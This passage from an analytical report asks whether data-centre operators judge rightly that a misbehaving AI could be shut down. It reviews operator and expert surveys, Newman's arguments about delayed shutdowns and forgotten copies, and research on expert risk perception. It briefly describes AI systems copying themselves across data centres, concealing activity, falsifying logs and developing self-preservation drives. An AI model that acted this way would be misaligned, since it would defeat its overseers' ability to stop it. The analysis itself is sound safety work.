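| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier series, because someone who would have answered no in 2024, thinking of the whole building, could still have ticked alarm analysis in 2025. Most of the changes between 2025 and 2026 are small enough to be chance, even if Uptime had drawn its respondents at random. The differences between uses are much clearer. Respondents are willing to let AI read the instruments, but most don't want it to control the equipment.

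The 2026 survey also asked respondents which benefits they saw in using AI in their operations. Of 618 people, 40% chose a lower risk of human error, down 11 percentage points in a year. That drop is too big to dismiss as noise. Donnellan and colleagues think the general decline in expectations is probably a reaction to repeated reports of AI systems making errors in businesses.

These answers don't establish what the respondents think about stopping AI. Someone might refuse to let AI operate breakers because one mistake could cut off a customer, yet be certain they could switch the AI off. A colleague might let AI sort the alarms every night but believe that nobody could shut down a system that had spread across several clouds. Both views are coherent, so the fall from 76% to 58% doesn't show whether confidence in controllability has grown or declined.

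This software is also about the easiest kind of AI to stop. Smolaks noted that it often needs only a server or two. One supplier, Vigilent, has used machine learning to control cooling since 2008 and says its product has never caused an outage, because safeguards restore full cooling if the AI has a problem. Smolaks lists "loss of control over automated functions" among common objections to AI in facilities, but the phrase there refers to giving up a job such as adjusting the cooling. It is still unclear whether operators are right to distrust the software. Smolaks observed that AI control of cooling has been proven to improve efficiency but has little support among them, and he expected testing to show before long whether the perceived risk was justified.

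Few organisations have any experience with AI built for data centres, and Donnellan and colleagues expect the survey answers to change as people gain some, "rather than basing their perceptions on reports about consumer chatbots". If that is right, many respondents with years of hands-on experience of power and cooling were judging AI much as a lay person would, from what they had read and heard. AI tools could also eventually weaken that hands-on experience. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raised the concern that staff who rely on such tools may lose skills.

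Uptime's respondents are a broader group than operators in the sense used here. The 2026 survey ran online in April and May, and 801 owners and operators of data centres answered at least one question. They include critical facilities and IT operations staff, but also senior executives, design engineers and consultants. The published results for AI do not separate the answers of hands-on staff from those of executives.

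People may also sound more confident in a survey than they do in conversation. In 2026, Uptime asked for the first time how far respondents trusted the operational data from their sensors, software and equipment. On average, more than 90% were very or mostly confident in its quality. Yet Donnellan and colleagues report that in private discussions many operators admit they do not trust their data, because their old systems are unreliable and their equipment doesn't work together. Trust in data is more relevant to the shutdown question than anything in the table, since a system that falsified its logs would exploit that trust.

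### AI experts and the off switch

AI experts, at least, have been asked a version of the shutdown question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 of them to rate nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". 35% agreed with that statement, and its average rating was 2.76 out of 5, slightly towards disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

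Field found that answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that we could turn it off, that future systems would have no goals of their own and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. People with different outlooks also tended to want development to move at different speeds. Respondents who wanted AI scientists that outperform humans soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build them.

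Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, including "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

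Reading the safety literature may make people worry, but the survey can't establish this, because people who already worry might be more likely to read it. The groups are also small. Only 23% of respondents knew the term at least fairly well, so 15% of that group is about four people. Safety researchers had by far the lowest average on the off-switch statement (1.29), but they made up 9.3% of respondents, which is ten people at most. All nine averages Field gives for them are consistent with a group of seven. Most of these researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's research.

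Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read a short passage, assigned at random. Three of the passages warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to call the effect significant. We might have expected a clearer shift if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, though five minutes of reading gives people little familiarity with a subject.

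The survey's results section is a more reliable source for its figures than its abstract. According to the abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the argument that most agents would tend to avoid shutdown. According to the results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

The survey provides only weak evidence about hands-on experience. Industry engineers and researchers averaged 2.71 on the off-switch statement and academics 2.93, so the industry group was, if anything, slightly less confident. But that group had fewer than 20 people, and working on AI in industry doesn't necessarily mean running the servers. The statement is also vague. Someone who disagreed might have been thinking of a chatbot that a company would be reluctant to withdraw, or of an AI that had escaped to another continent.

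The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Suppose 39 of the 111 respondents (35%) agreed with the off-switch statement. The true share among everyone invited would be 93% if all the non-respondents would also have agreed, and 4% if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule out 20% or 50%. Field thought people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, in which case 35% is probably too low.

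The ISACA and Uptime polls have the same problem, because their respondents also chose to take part. A larger opt-in sample doesn't fix it, because thousands of volunteers can differ from everyone else in the same way as a hundred. These polls are better at showing that a view exists, or that one group of volunteers differs greatly from another, than at measuring how common the view is in a profession.

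*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The centre concluded that they were mostly not preoccupied with existential threats. Open questions like this one avoid suggesting answers, but the responses don't show why people left out other concerns. A researcher who named misinformation might think a dangerous AI would be easy to switch off, think one is unlikely to exist, or simply be more worried about misinformation.

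### What practitioners argue

To learn why people hold their views, we have to turn to individuals, because survey percentages don't include reasons. Steve Newman co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs. At Google he was technical lead on the company's first transactional database to span several regions. He then founded Scalyr, which analyses server logs to help operations teams solve problems faster, according to Mixergy's *Founder of Google Docs takes on a big problem*. His experience is with the software behind large online services, not with power equipment such as generators and breakers. He now chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, so he has spent much more time on AI risk than most engineers.

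Newman wrote *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* for his newsletter, Second Thoughts, soon after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. He asked whether people would press a shutdown button, setting aside the possibility that an AI might disable it.

He thought the people in charge would put off a shutdown because they would have money, careers and friendships tied up in keeping the system running. A shutdown would harm particular customers and shareholders, while its benefit, a lower chance of an uncertain disaster, would be spread across everyone on Earth. They would always have a reason to wait for more analysis. He compared this with NASA's decision to leave its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached. Moving it indoors would have delayed the launch, and by the time the hurricane was unmistakable, it was too late.

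Newman bases his more technical argument on his experience building services. He imagined an engineer at OpenAI discovering that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, was preparing to copy itself across the internet. The engineer would have to stop ChatGPT and several services that gave other companies' software access to the model, perhaps dozens of systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft would also have to shut down the versions it ran. Both companies probably had more copies in internal experiments that nobody had systematically catalogued. In a short story at the end of the essay, an engineer quickly shuts down the store of knowledge that a rogue system's agents share, but forgets a duplicate kept for testing.

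He had a real example of a shutdown that was reversed without any resistance from the AI. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to post offensive material. About a week later, staff accidentally put it back online during testing.

The events of 2026 give this argument mixed support. The July break-in mostly involved an unreleased research model, which fits the worry about internal experiments. The worry about reluctance to shut systems down has less support, since OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs on the day they found the agents. But test runs have no paying customers, which made them easier to stop. Anthropic's two models did have customers, and they went offline in June because a government ordered it. That looks more like Newman's proposed remedy than a refutation, since he wanted an independent body to make the decision, with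 clear criteria agreed in advance and regular rehearsals. Even with those measures, he considered "we can always shut it down" an "extremely questionable safety plan".

One reader replied that Newman had misread the Altman affair. The reader argued that the board lost support because it turned out to have no good reason for firing Altman, so switching off an AI would work as long as there was a real reason to do it. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it doesn't address the problem of uncatalogued copies.

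Jamie Norton, who heads information security at Australia's corporate regulator, implies a more hopeful view. In *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, Norton (2026) wrote that many organisations don't know what they would do if one of their AI systems caused a serious security incident the next morning. On this view, being unprepared to halt AI is a planning gap, which an organisation could close by deciding who has the authority to halt a system and by testing the procedure. Norton was discussing systems that organisations use themselves, not one that had copied itself elsewhere. He is also vice chair of the board of ISACA, which sells AI courses and credentials.

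Michael Vermeer of RAND makes the fuller case that shutdown is manageable, and his confidence doesn't rest on having run a data centre. He told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, and that existing security tools could isolate or contain a system if defenders knew where it was running.

We can't infer what operators in general believe from essays and interviews like these. People with strong or unusual views are more likely to write essays, and journalists look for quotable people to interview. An engineer who thinks the question is silly, or who isn't sure, has little reason to post about it. The essays and interviews are still useful for their arguments, which we can assess without knowing how many people share them.

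Newman and Vermeer disagree less than they seem to. Vermeer's confidence depends on knowing where the system is running, and Newman doubts that a company would know where all its copies were. Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips be built to stop unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. Cutting off the messages would then stop even a forgotten copy, if it was running on such a chip. But a fault in the message system could also shut down many machines that nobody wanted to stop.

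Without such chips, a shutdown depends on having a complete list of copies. A company can partly check this without switching anything off. It can ask the staff who run a model to list every running copy, then have a second team search the test servers and cloud accounts for any they missed.

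## Do people who know or work beside a hazard judge it more accurately?

Psychologists have compared experts' and lay people's judgments of danger since the 1970s. Later researchers asked similar questions of people who work in nuclear plants, on building sites, in mines and in helicopters. A few of these studies checked people's judgments against what had actually happened. None concerned AI, so they apply to operators' views of AI only by analogy.

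Most of this work measures risk perception, which is how likely and how serious a person thinks a danger is. A lay person has no training or work experience in the matter they are judging, so an engineer can be an expert on generators and a lay person on AI.

### Deaths and dread

According to the best-known account, experts judge a risk by how many deaths they expect from it, while lay people respond more to how dreadful and unfamiliar it seems. This account comes largely from the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked four groups to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, ranging from swimming to nuclear power. One group was made up of 15 experts from varied fields. The others were students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and members of the Active Club (a community service organisation).

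Each person ranked the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the bottom item. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts rated it much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power as riskier.

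The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, against 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.)

These figures don't necessarily show which group was more accurate, because the question was about "risk" and the groups may have understood the word differently. Someone could know that nuclear power kills few people in a normal year and still rank it first because of what might happen in a disastrous one. When the researchers asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had concluded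 that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and that the odds against such an accident in the coming year were about two million to one.

All four groups also rated the items on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. The experts' ratings of these qualities were much like everyone else's, and all the groups put nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. But the qualities were unrelated to how risky the experts thought the items were. For the League members and the students, dread, the likelihood that a mishap would kill, and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years together predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly.

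The death figures used to judge accuracy were also less reliable for some hazards than for others. Officials can count deaths from handguns, but Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that the figures for nuclear power came from uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. The comparison for nuclear power therefore partly measured whether experts agreed with other experts. Scoring operators' views on AI shutdown against AI specialists' forecasts would have the same problem.

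In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that when lay people estimated deaths directly, they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated how often particular causes killed people, perhaps because they heard about those causes often or could easily remember or imagine them. Telling people to avoid these biases did not help.

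The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought researchers had overstated public ignorance. Sjöberg (1992), in *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, reported that Swedes' average estimates of deaths from various causes were in the right order and, except for a gross underestimate of heart attack deaths, close to the true numbers. Individual answers varied enormously, though, so the average was much more accurate than most people's own estimates.

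Sjöberg also doubted that dread explains as much as the early work suggested. That work used small convenience samples and analysed group averages, which hide disagreement between individuals. When Gardner and Gould analysed individual answers from the general population in 1989, qualities such as dread explained considerably less. In a study by Sjöberg, 157 people rated 43 risks. Their average ratings of a risk's size correlated almost perfectly with its perceived probability (0.97), while their average demands for reducing it correlated with its perceived consequences (0.81). These correlations also use averages, so his criticism applies to them too, but they suggest that someone can call a danger small and still want a lot done about it.

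### How much better are the experts?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the more recent ones the groups differed socially and demographically in ways related to how people judge risk.

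Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, set out these criticisms in more detail before running their own study of pilots. Most earlier studies had not checked accuracy at all, and none had matched experts and lay people on age, education, social class, culture and gender. A later Dutch study of the millennium bug, the software fault that people feared would cause computer failures in the year 2000, did not match its groups either. Of its computer experts, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the lay group. The experts were also ten years younger on average. Any difference in the two groups' views could reflect these characteristics instead of what they knew about computers.

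Thomson and colleagues recognised a reasonable defence of such studies. Most computer experts were young, highly educated men, so experts chosen to resemble the public would have represented the profession poorly. A comparison of today's data centre staff with the public would also have to choose between staff who resemble the public and staff who are typical of their profession.

Rowe and Wright's review removes much of the support for assuming that experts judge hazards more accurately than other people. It cannot establish that experts are no better, because the nine studies it covers were flawed and mostly did not measure accuracy.

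The next study, *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), dealt with several of these problems. It compared underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, with university students. The underwriters were a larger and more uniform group than the 15 experts of the 1970s, and the task resembled the underwriters' work. The researchers also avoided the word "risk" and asked directly how often things happen.

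Some questions were about the overall chance of dying from a condition, and others were about the chance of dying from it once you have it. These can be very different. Hardly anyone in a rich country dies of rabies, but almost everyone who develops it does. Both groups overestimated both kinds of probability. They also underestimated the ratios between pairs of dangers, a mistake such as thinking one cause of death is ten times as common as another when it is a hundred times as common. Both groups were quite good at ranking the dangers. The underwriters did slightly better on a number of measures.

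That is a small advantage for people who assess risk for a living. Underwriters are presumably also older than students and have had more time to see friends and relatives fall ill, so their work may not explain the whole difference.

One difficulty is deciding who counts as an expert. Sjöberg described an American comparison in which environmental experts' rankings of risks had little in common with the public's. He also described a French one in which hygiene and safety experts in Bordeaux ranked risks in almost the same order as the public but rated them lower. He suspected that the French experts were less expert, since it seems unlikely that anyone could know about all the risks in that study. He also cited a case in which teams of specialists estimated the probability of a failure in a nuclear plant. Their initial answers differed by up to a factor of 50 but converged after the teams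 saw one another's work, which may reflect better information or just conformity.

### Feeling safer, spotting hazards and being right

Workers who work near a hazard resemble operators more closely than professional risk researchers do. Research on these workers covers three effects that are easy to confuse. Experience might lower people's sense of danger, help them notice particular hazards, or make their estimates more accurate.

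Suppose a technician rates the danger of a data centre's battery room at 2 out of 10, and a visitor rates it at 7. The technician may be the only one who would notice a swollen battery. But to tell whose rating was more accurate, we would need to know how often such rooms catch fire or injure someone.

Researchers in Sweden studied 236 people from ten occupational groups at two nuclear power plants. Those who knew less about radiation and its risks felt they faced greater radiation risks at work. General anxiety was unrelated to perceived risk, so a tendency to worry about everything does not explain the difference. On average, the staff rated the radiation risks of their jobs as about middling compared with other risks.

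The lower ratings may mean that knowledge corrects exaggerated fears, but a lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. Most of the staff were satisfied with safety at work, but temporary workers hired through outside contractors were less often satisfied. If these workers know less about radiation and also do dirtier work, their higher ratings could be right.

*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* describes a Finnish survey of 428 employees at a nuclear plant, which used questions from earlier surveys of the public and of industrial workers. The employees thought nuclear plants were safer, and a serious accident less likely, than the public did. Overall, they felt no more at risk at work than workers in other industries did. Employees who thought an accident more likely were less committed to the organisation. Worry may have weakened their loyalty, or loyal employees may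 have been reluctant to think badly of the plant.

In construction, people with more years of work also rated their tasks as less dangerous. Lafuente, Abad and Vaillant (2018), in *Safety Disconnect*, analysed interviews with 558 construction workers and 215 safety experts in Spain, who rated how hazardous their own tasks were from 1 (not at all dangerous) to 5 (extremely dangerous). The paper calls this scale "perceived safety", even though a high score means danger, so it reports the result as a negative effect of experience on perceived safety. The effect did not differ significantly between workers and safety experts.

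The safety experts, who averaged 242 hours of safety training, gave higher danger ratings the more training they had, while more training went with slightly lower ratings among the workers, who averaged 21 hours. The experts' average rating was a little higher than the workers' (3.61 against 3.40), but the workers were more likely to call their tasks extremely dangerous.

Lafuente and colleagues interpret these results as overconfidence, suggesting that repeating a task creates a "naïve safety" and that formal training makes experts too certain of their assessments. Either could be true, but they did not ask participants how certain they were or compare the ratings with accidents. Experienced workers may instead have moved on to safer tasks, or become better at doing dangerous ones. A safety expert who spends much of the week in an office is also rating a different job from the one a scaffolder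 rates.

*Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training* (Eiter and Bellanca, 2020) analysed a hazard-recognition experiment by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American government research body. The 49 participants were safety professionals, experienced miners, new miners and mining engineering students. Each looked at 32 panoramic images of a surface limestone mine on a 360-degree screen and pressed a button on seeing a hazard. Eight of the images contained no hazards, and the other 24 contained 101 in total, such as a small vehicle parked close to an overloaded haul truck.

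Safety professionals found significantly more hazards than students, but no other difference between the groups was significant. The experienced miners averaged almost 14 years in the industry, yet they did not do significantly better than new miners with about seven months or students with hardly any experience. Each group had between 11 and 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

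Other research also suggests that the kind of experience matters. Perlman and colleagues, whose work Eiter and Bellanca summarise, expected construction superintendents to find more hazards than safety directors or civil engineering students. The safety directors found the most, although they had worked for about as many years as the superintendents. In another study, by Bahn, underground coal miners recognised only 43% of the hazards in a test. Ordinary experience does seem to help with local dangers, however. Workers who haven't recently worked in a particular environment, such as an underground coal mine, are less likely to recognise the hazards specific to it, such as a dangerous roof.

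NIOSH's participants also found more hazards if they were more risk-averse. But the score was the percentage of hazards found, with no deduction for false alarms, so cautious people may have scored higher partly by pressing the button more often. Among the safety professionals, a general taste for risk made no significant difference. Hazard-specific training had no significant effect either, but this comparison was weak because only 11 of the 49 participants said they had not had any, and all the miners had completed compulsory training that covers hazards.

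### Accurate pilots who take more risks

The helicopter study by Thomson and colleagues is unusual because it measured perceived risk, accuracy and willingness to take risks in the same people. It compared 36 experienced Turkish military pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, which removed several of the differences that Rowe and Wright had criticised.

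Everyone rated how risky 13 kinds of incident were, from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the ratings with each kind's share of recorded incidents. The table lists the five kinds that experienced pilots rated significantly lower than trainees did, followed by two of the most common kinds.

| Incident | Trainees' average rating | Experienced pilots' average rating | Share of recorded incidents |
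|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical failure | 50 | 30 | 0% |
| Birdstrike | 46 | 30 | 0% |
| Lightning strike | 69 | 49 | 0% |
| Main rotor blade failure | 77 | 60 | 2.5% |
| Hydraulic failure | 60 | 49 | 7.4% |
| Power drop | 60 | 59 | 11.1% |
| Hitting a wire, water or the ground in low flight | 82 | 81 | 11.1% |

Across all 13 kinds of accident, the experienced pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the recorded frequencies, while the trainees' had almost none (-0.04). This is some of the best evidence that hands-on experience can improve judgments of risk. Trainees, who lack that experience, may overestimate how often very rare accidents happen because instructors probably discuss them about as much as common ones.

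The pilots' accuracy was still low in absolute terms, perhaps because they considered more than frequency. When two incidents were equally common, they tended to rate the one more likely to injure or kill someone as riskier. That is sensible, but it doesn't fit the claim that experts judge risk only by expected deaths or accidents.

The record the pilots were scored against is also short. Its percentages correspond to just 81 incidents, and three of the 13 kinds of incident do not appear in it. A kind that really made up 3% of incidents would be missing from about one in twelve records of this length. The experienced pilots did well partly because they gave low ratings to kinds of incident that had not happened, so they might have scored worse against a longer record.

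The participants also chose between a cautious and a risky action in five imaginary situations. In one, a helicopter pilot returning to base with a failed main generator is asked to make a long detour to collect casualties from a traffic accident. In another, young people at a holiday spot wave, and the pilot can fly low to greet them. Men with more flying hours tended to choose more of the risky options (a correlation of 0.42).

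Thomson and colleagues suggest that pilots become overconfident as their flying improves. A risky choice can be reasonable for a veteran, who may safely manage a generator failure that would be too much for a trainee, but flying low to impress holidaymakers is harder to defend. Age could also explain some of the result, because the trainees were 22 to 24 and the experienced pilots 27 to 41. The researchers thought this unlikely, and cited a study in which the circumstances of crashes varied little between pilots in their forties and those in their early sixties. We can't infer much from that study about how men change between their early twenties and their thirties.

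If the pattern is real, the same experience can teach people more about a hazard and lead them to take more risks. For example, a pilot who correctly believes that a failure is rare may also keep flying after it happens.

### Do unworried people choose the work?

People who work with a technology may be calm about it because they were already calm when they chose the work. Sjöberg described a study of Swedish students aged 18 and 19, in their last year of school, in which those preparing for university courses in science and technology were much less concerned about nuclear risks than the others, although they had no expert knowledge yet. This difference was even larger than the one between the sexes, which researchers always find when they ask about radiation. Some of these students would later become experts, and they would already have been less concerned before their training.

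Other evidence also suggests that knowledge alone does little to reassure people. In the general population, people who know more about a risk tend to see it as smaller, but Sjöberg put the correlation at only about 0.2, which means knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. The correlation disappears when knowledge is self-rated.

General attitudes may matter more. Using Swedish data on nuclear waste from 1987, Sjöberg found that a model in which attitudes to nuclear power shaped perceived risk fitted better than one in which perceived risk shaped attitudes. Data from a few months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident suggested instead that a sense of personal danger drove the change in attitudes. He concluded that people who face no acute danger may judge a risk largely by their overall view of the technology. A better fit does not prove causation, but the idea is plausible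 and may apply to AI shutdown, since most people who consider it today are not facing an emergency.

Self-selection can't explain everything, however. Everyone in the Swedish plant study had taken a job at a nuclear plant, and those who knew more about radiation still reported lower risks. The Turkish trainees and experienced pilots had all chosen to fly helicopters, yet the trainees rated several incidents as more dangerous.

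But selection continues after people are hired. If frightened workers leave, those who remain will look calmer with each year of service, even if nobody changes their mind. The Finnish finding that worried employees were less committed fits this explanation. To distinguish selection from a real effect of experience, researchers would need to question recruits on their first day and again years later, including those who had left.

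Self-selected workers may still be right. A student who enjoys physics may worry less about radiation because they understand it better. Selection only means that we can't treat each worker's lack of worry as independent evidence that the danger is small.

### Knowing the place and knowing the danger

The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2013), in *Managing risk familiarity*, separates familiarity with an overall situation from familiarity with the risk itself. He is writing about how worried people feel, not how accurately they judge the risk. Both reduce worry, he argues, but familiarity with the risk reduces it much more. A tour of a chemical plant should therefore include the parts that frighten the neighbours.

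One of Sandman's examples suggests that calm is not a reliable sign of knowledge. Some electricity companies offered to send a technician to measure the electromagnetic fields in the homes of customers who were worried about power lines. Almost all the homeowners who accepted became less concerned as they collected readings, even when the readings were comparatively high. Sandman gives no figures, but if he is right, becoming familiar with a risk can calm people even when what they learn isn't especially reassuring.

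Workers can also respond less to a danger as they get used to it. According to Sandman, new and long-serving employees both have more accidents than those in between, the new ones because they don't know what they are doing and the long-serving ones because they are no longer so careful. He points out that every worker has so far gone their whole career without being killed on the job, so judging by their own experience, the job never seems deadly.

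Workers can learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from an uneventful career. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, about 97% of 30-year careers there will pass without one. If the chance is 1 in 100, about 74% still will. A worker who retires after 30 quiet years has learned that the plant is not extremely dangerous, but has little basis for judging which of those two risks is the real one.

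Sandman knew of no evidence that teaching workers about habituation reduces it. He preferred to make parts of a job feel unfamiliar from time to time, for instance by changing the style of a fire-door sign that everyone has stopped noticing. He did not know whether anyone had tested that idea.

A sense of control can also lower people's estimates of danger. When Sjöberg asked Swedes about a range of risks, they rated alcohol as the greatest risk to people in general but the smallest to themselves. In his separate study of sunbathing and related risks, the more control people thought they had over a risk, the further they rated their own danger below everyone else's. For risks they felt unable to control, the two ratings were about the same.

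Data centre operators control breakers, cooling and network links. They could judge that control accurately and still underestimate the chance that an AI system would cause trouble at their own site, as drinkers underestimate the chance that alcohol will harm them. Nobody appears to have tested this with them.

### What carries over to operators judging AI

The studies give us some reason to trust operators when they compare familiar failures with one another. Experienced pilots were better than trainees at telling common incidents from rare ones, and underwriters ranked dangers in roughly the right order. An operator who says that a generator is more likely to fail than a breaker is making a similar judgment. We should be more cautious about any probabilities the operator gives, since the underwriters misjudged those.

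The mining and construction research suggests that the kind of experience an operator has matters as well as the amount. The people who did best had jobs that required them to look for hazards. Their nearest counterparts in a data centre are probably those who inspect backup power, investigate outages or plan the shutdown of whole rooms. In AI, they might be security staff who hunt for intruders or misbehaving agents. Someone who has spent 20 years keeping servers running may be more like the construction superintendents, who knew their sites well but missed hazards that the safety directors found. This analogy rests on small studies, so it is better for deciding whom to consult than for dismissing anyone's judgment.

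An operator's lack of worry is much weaker evidence. It could come from knowledge, habituation, self-selection or a sense of control, and the worker studies show how hard these are to separate even for hazards that have existed for decades. An operator's ability to name what would go wrong is more informative. For example, an operator who isn't worried about a shutdown might still mention that the batteries would take over and that a second network link enters through another building. Safety professionals relied on this kind of knowledge to find hazards in the mine.

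Self-selection probably affects some operators more than others. Many people chose data centre work before anyone connected it with dangerous AI, so their choice of career reveals little about their attitude to AI. People who run training clusters at an AI company are more likely to have been enthusiastic about AI already when they joined. Unfortunately, they also have the best opportunities to see models behave strangely.

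Operators' jobs may also affect which dangers they emphasise. Sjöberg observed that what experts say about a risk seems to depend on the role they have accepted. He contrasted "protectors", who tend to warn people, with "promoters", who often worry about the economic cost of too much caution. An operator can play both roles. Concern about protecting customers from outages may make operators wary of letting AI control the cooling, as most of Uptime's respondents were. But a deliberate shutdown is also an outage, so the same concern could lead them to stress the dangers of switching AI off.

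Sandman's distinction fits the central difficulty, because an AI system that resisted shutdown would be an unfamiliar risk in a very familiar setting. An operator who walks past the same racks every day may feel comfortable there whatever is running on them. OpenAI's engineers had this problem in July 2026, when they rebuilt a familiar service without recognising what the agents were doing.

The risks from AI may also change more quickly than those from most of the hazards in these studies. Thomson and colleagues argue that people can learn about rare aviation accidents partly because the probabilities stay much the same for long periods. A helicopter's hydraulics are about as likely to fail next year as this year, so what a pilot learns from an accident report remains useful. Much of what operators know about breakers and batteries also remains useful, but what they have learned from hosting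 AI models is less likely to, because newer models may be able to do things that earlier ones could not.

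## Which parts of a shutdown can experience teach?

People learn to judge something well when they soon find out whether they were right. Operators get this kind of feedback on some steps of a shutdown and almost never on others. An experienced operator could therefore be a reliable judge of how a breaker will behave but still misjudge whether an AI system running in several countries can be shut down.

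### When can we trust an experienced person's intuition?

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had seen opposite evidence on this question. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made excellent decisions under time pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

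Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

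Fire commanders can learn to recognise when a burning building is about to collapse, because it usually gives some sign and a commander with ten years' service has seen many fires. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell which newborn babies were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't say how at first, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Share traders can't learn to predict prices this way, however long they practise, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

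Cues can be reliable without making the outcome certain. A good poker player can lose any one hand but will make better bets than a weaker player over thousands of hands.

Feeling certain is a bad guide to whether someone meets these conditions. Kahneman and Klein point out that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. For example, an operator may be very sure which breaker feeds a rack after seeing it on a diagram, reading it on a label and hearing it from two colleagues, even though all four sources may be based on the same old drawing. A better guide is how often the operator has opened that breaker and watched which machines turned off.

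These conditions apply to intuition, but operators also reason from diagrams and calculations. An engineer who has never run a set of batteries flat can still work out roughly how long they will last. That estimate may be good, but its quality depends on the figures for capacity and load, which other people can check without relying on the engineer's experience.

### Experts at some tasks and beginners at others

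Some professions meet the two conditions much better than others. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly chosen experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had mostly chosen experts in static subjects, such as physics. This helps explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions about how good experts are.

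Shanteau's review, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it, found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The successful groups tended to work with predictable outcomes and good feedback, and to judge things that stay the same during examination.

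Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. The operator's case is closely parallel. A faulty breaker is like an accounting error, which nobody is trying to hide, while an AI system that conceals its activity is more like a fraudster.

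The two psychologists emphasised different things about whether experts know their limits. In Klein's experience, engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence. They work with standard methods and clear feedback, and their mistakes have direct consequences. Operators' work has all of these features, which is a reason to expect them to know their limits too. Kahneman was more interested in professionals who use knowledge that suits one purpose for another. Financial analysts, for instance, may judge a firm's prospects well and then wrongly assume that they can tell whether its shares are cheap.

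Both agreed that it is hard for anyone, including the expert, to tell where someone's expertise ends. A structural engineer can easily see that a chemistry question is outside their field. An operator may find the limit of their expertise harder to see, because people use "shutdown" both for turning off a server and for stopping an AI system everywhere.

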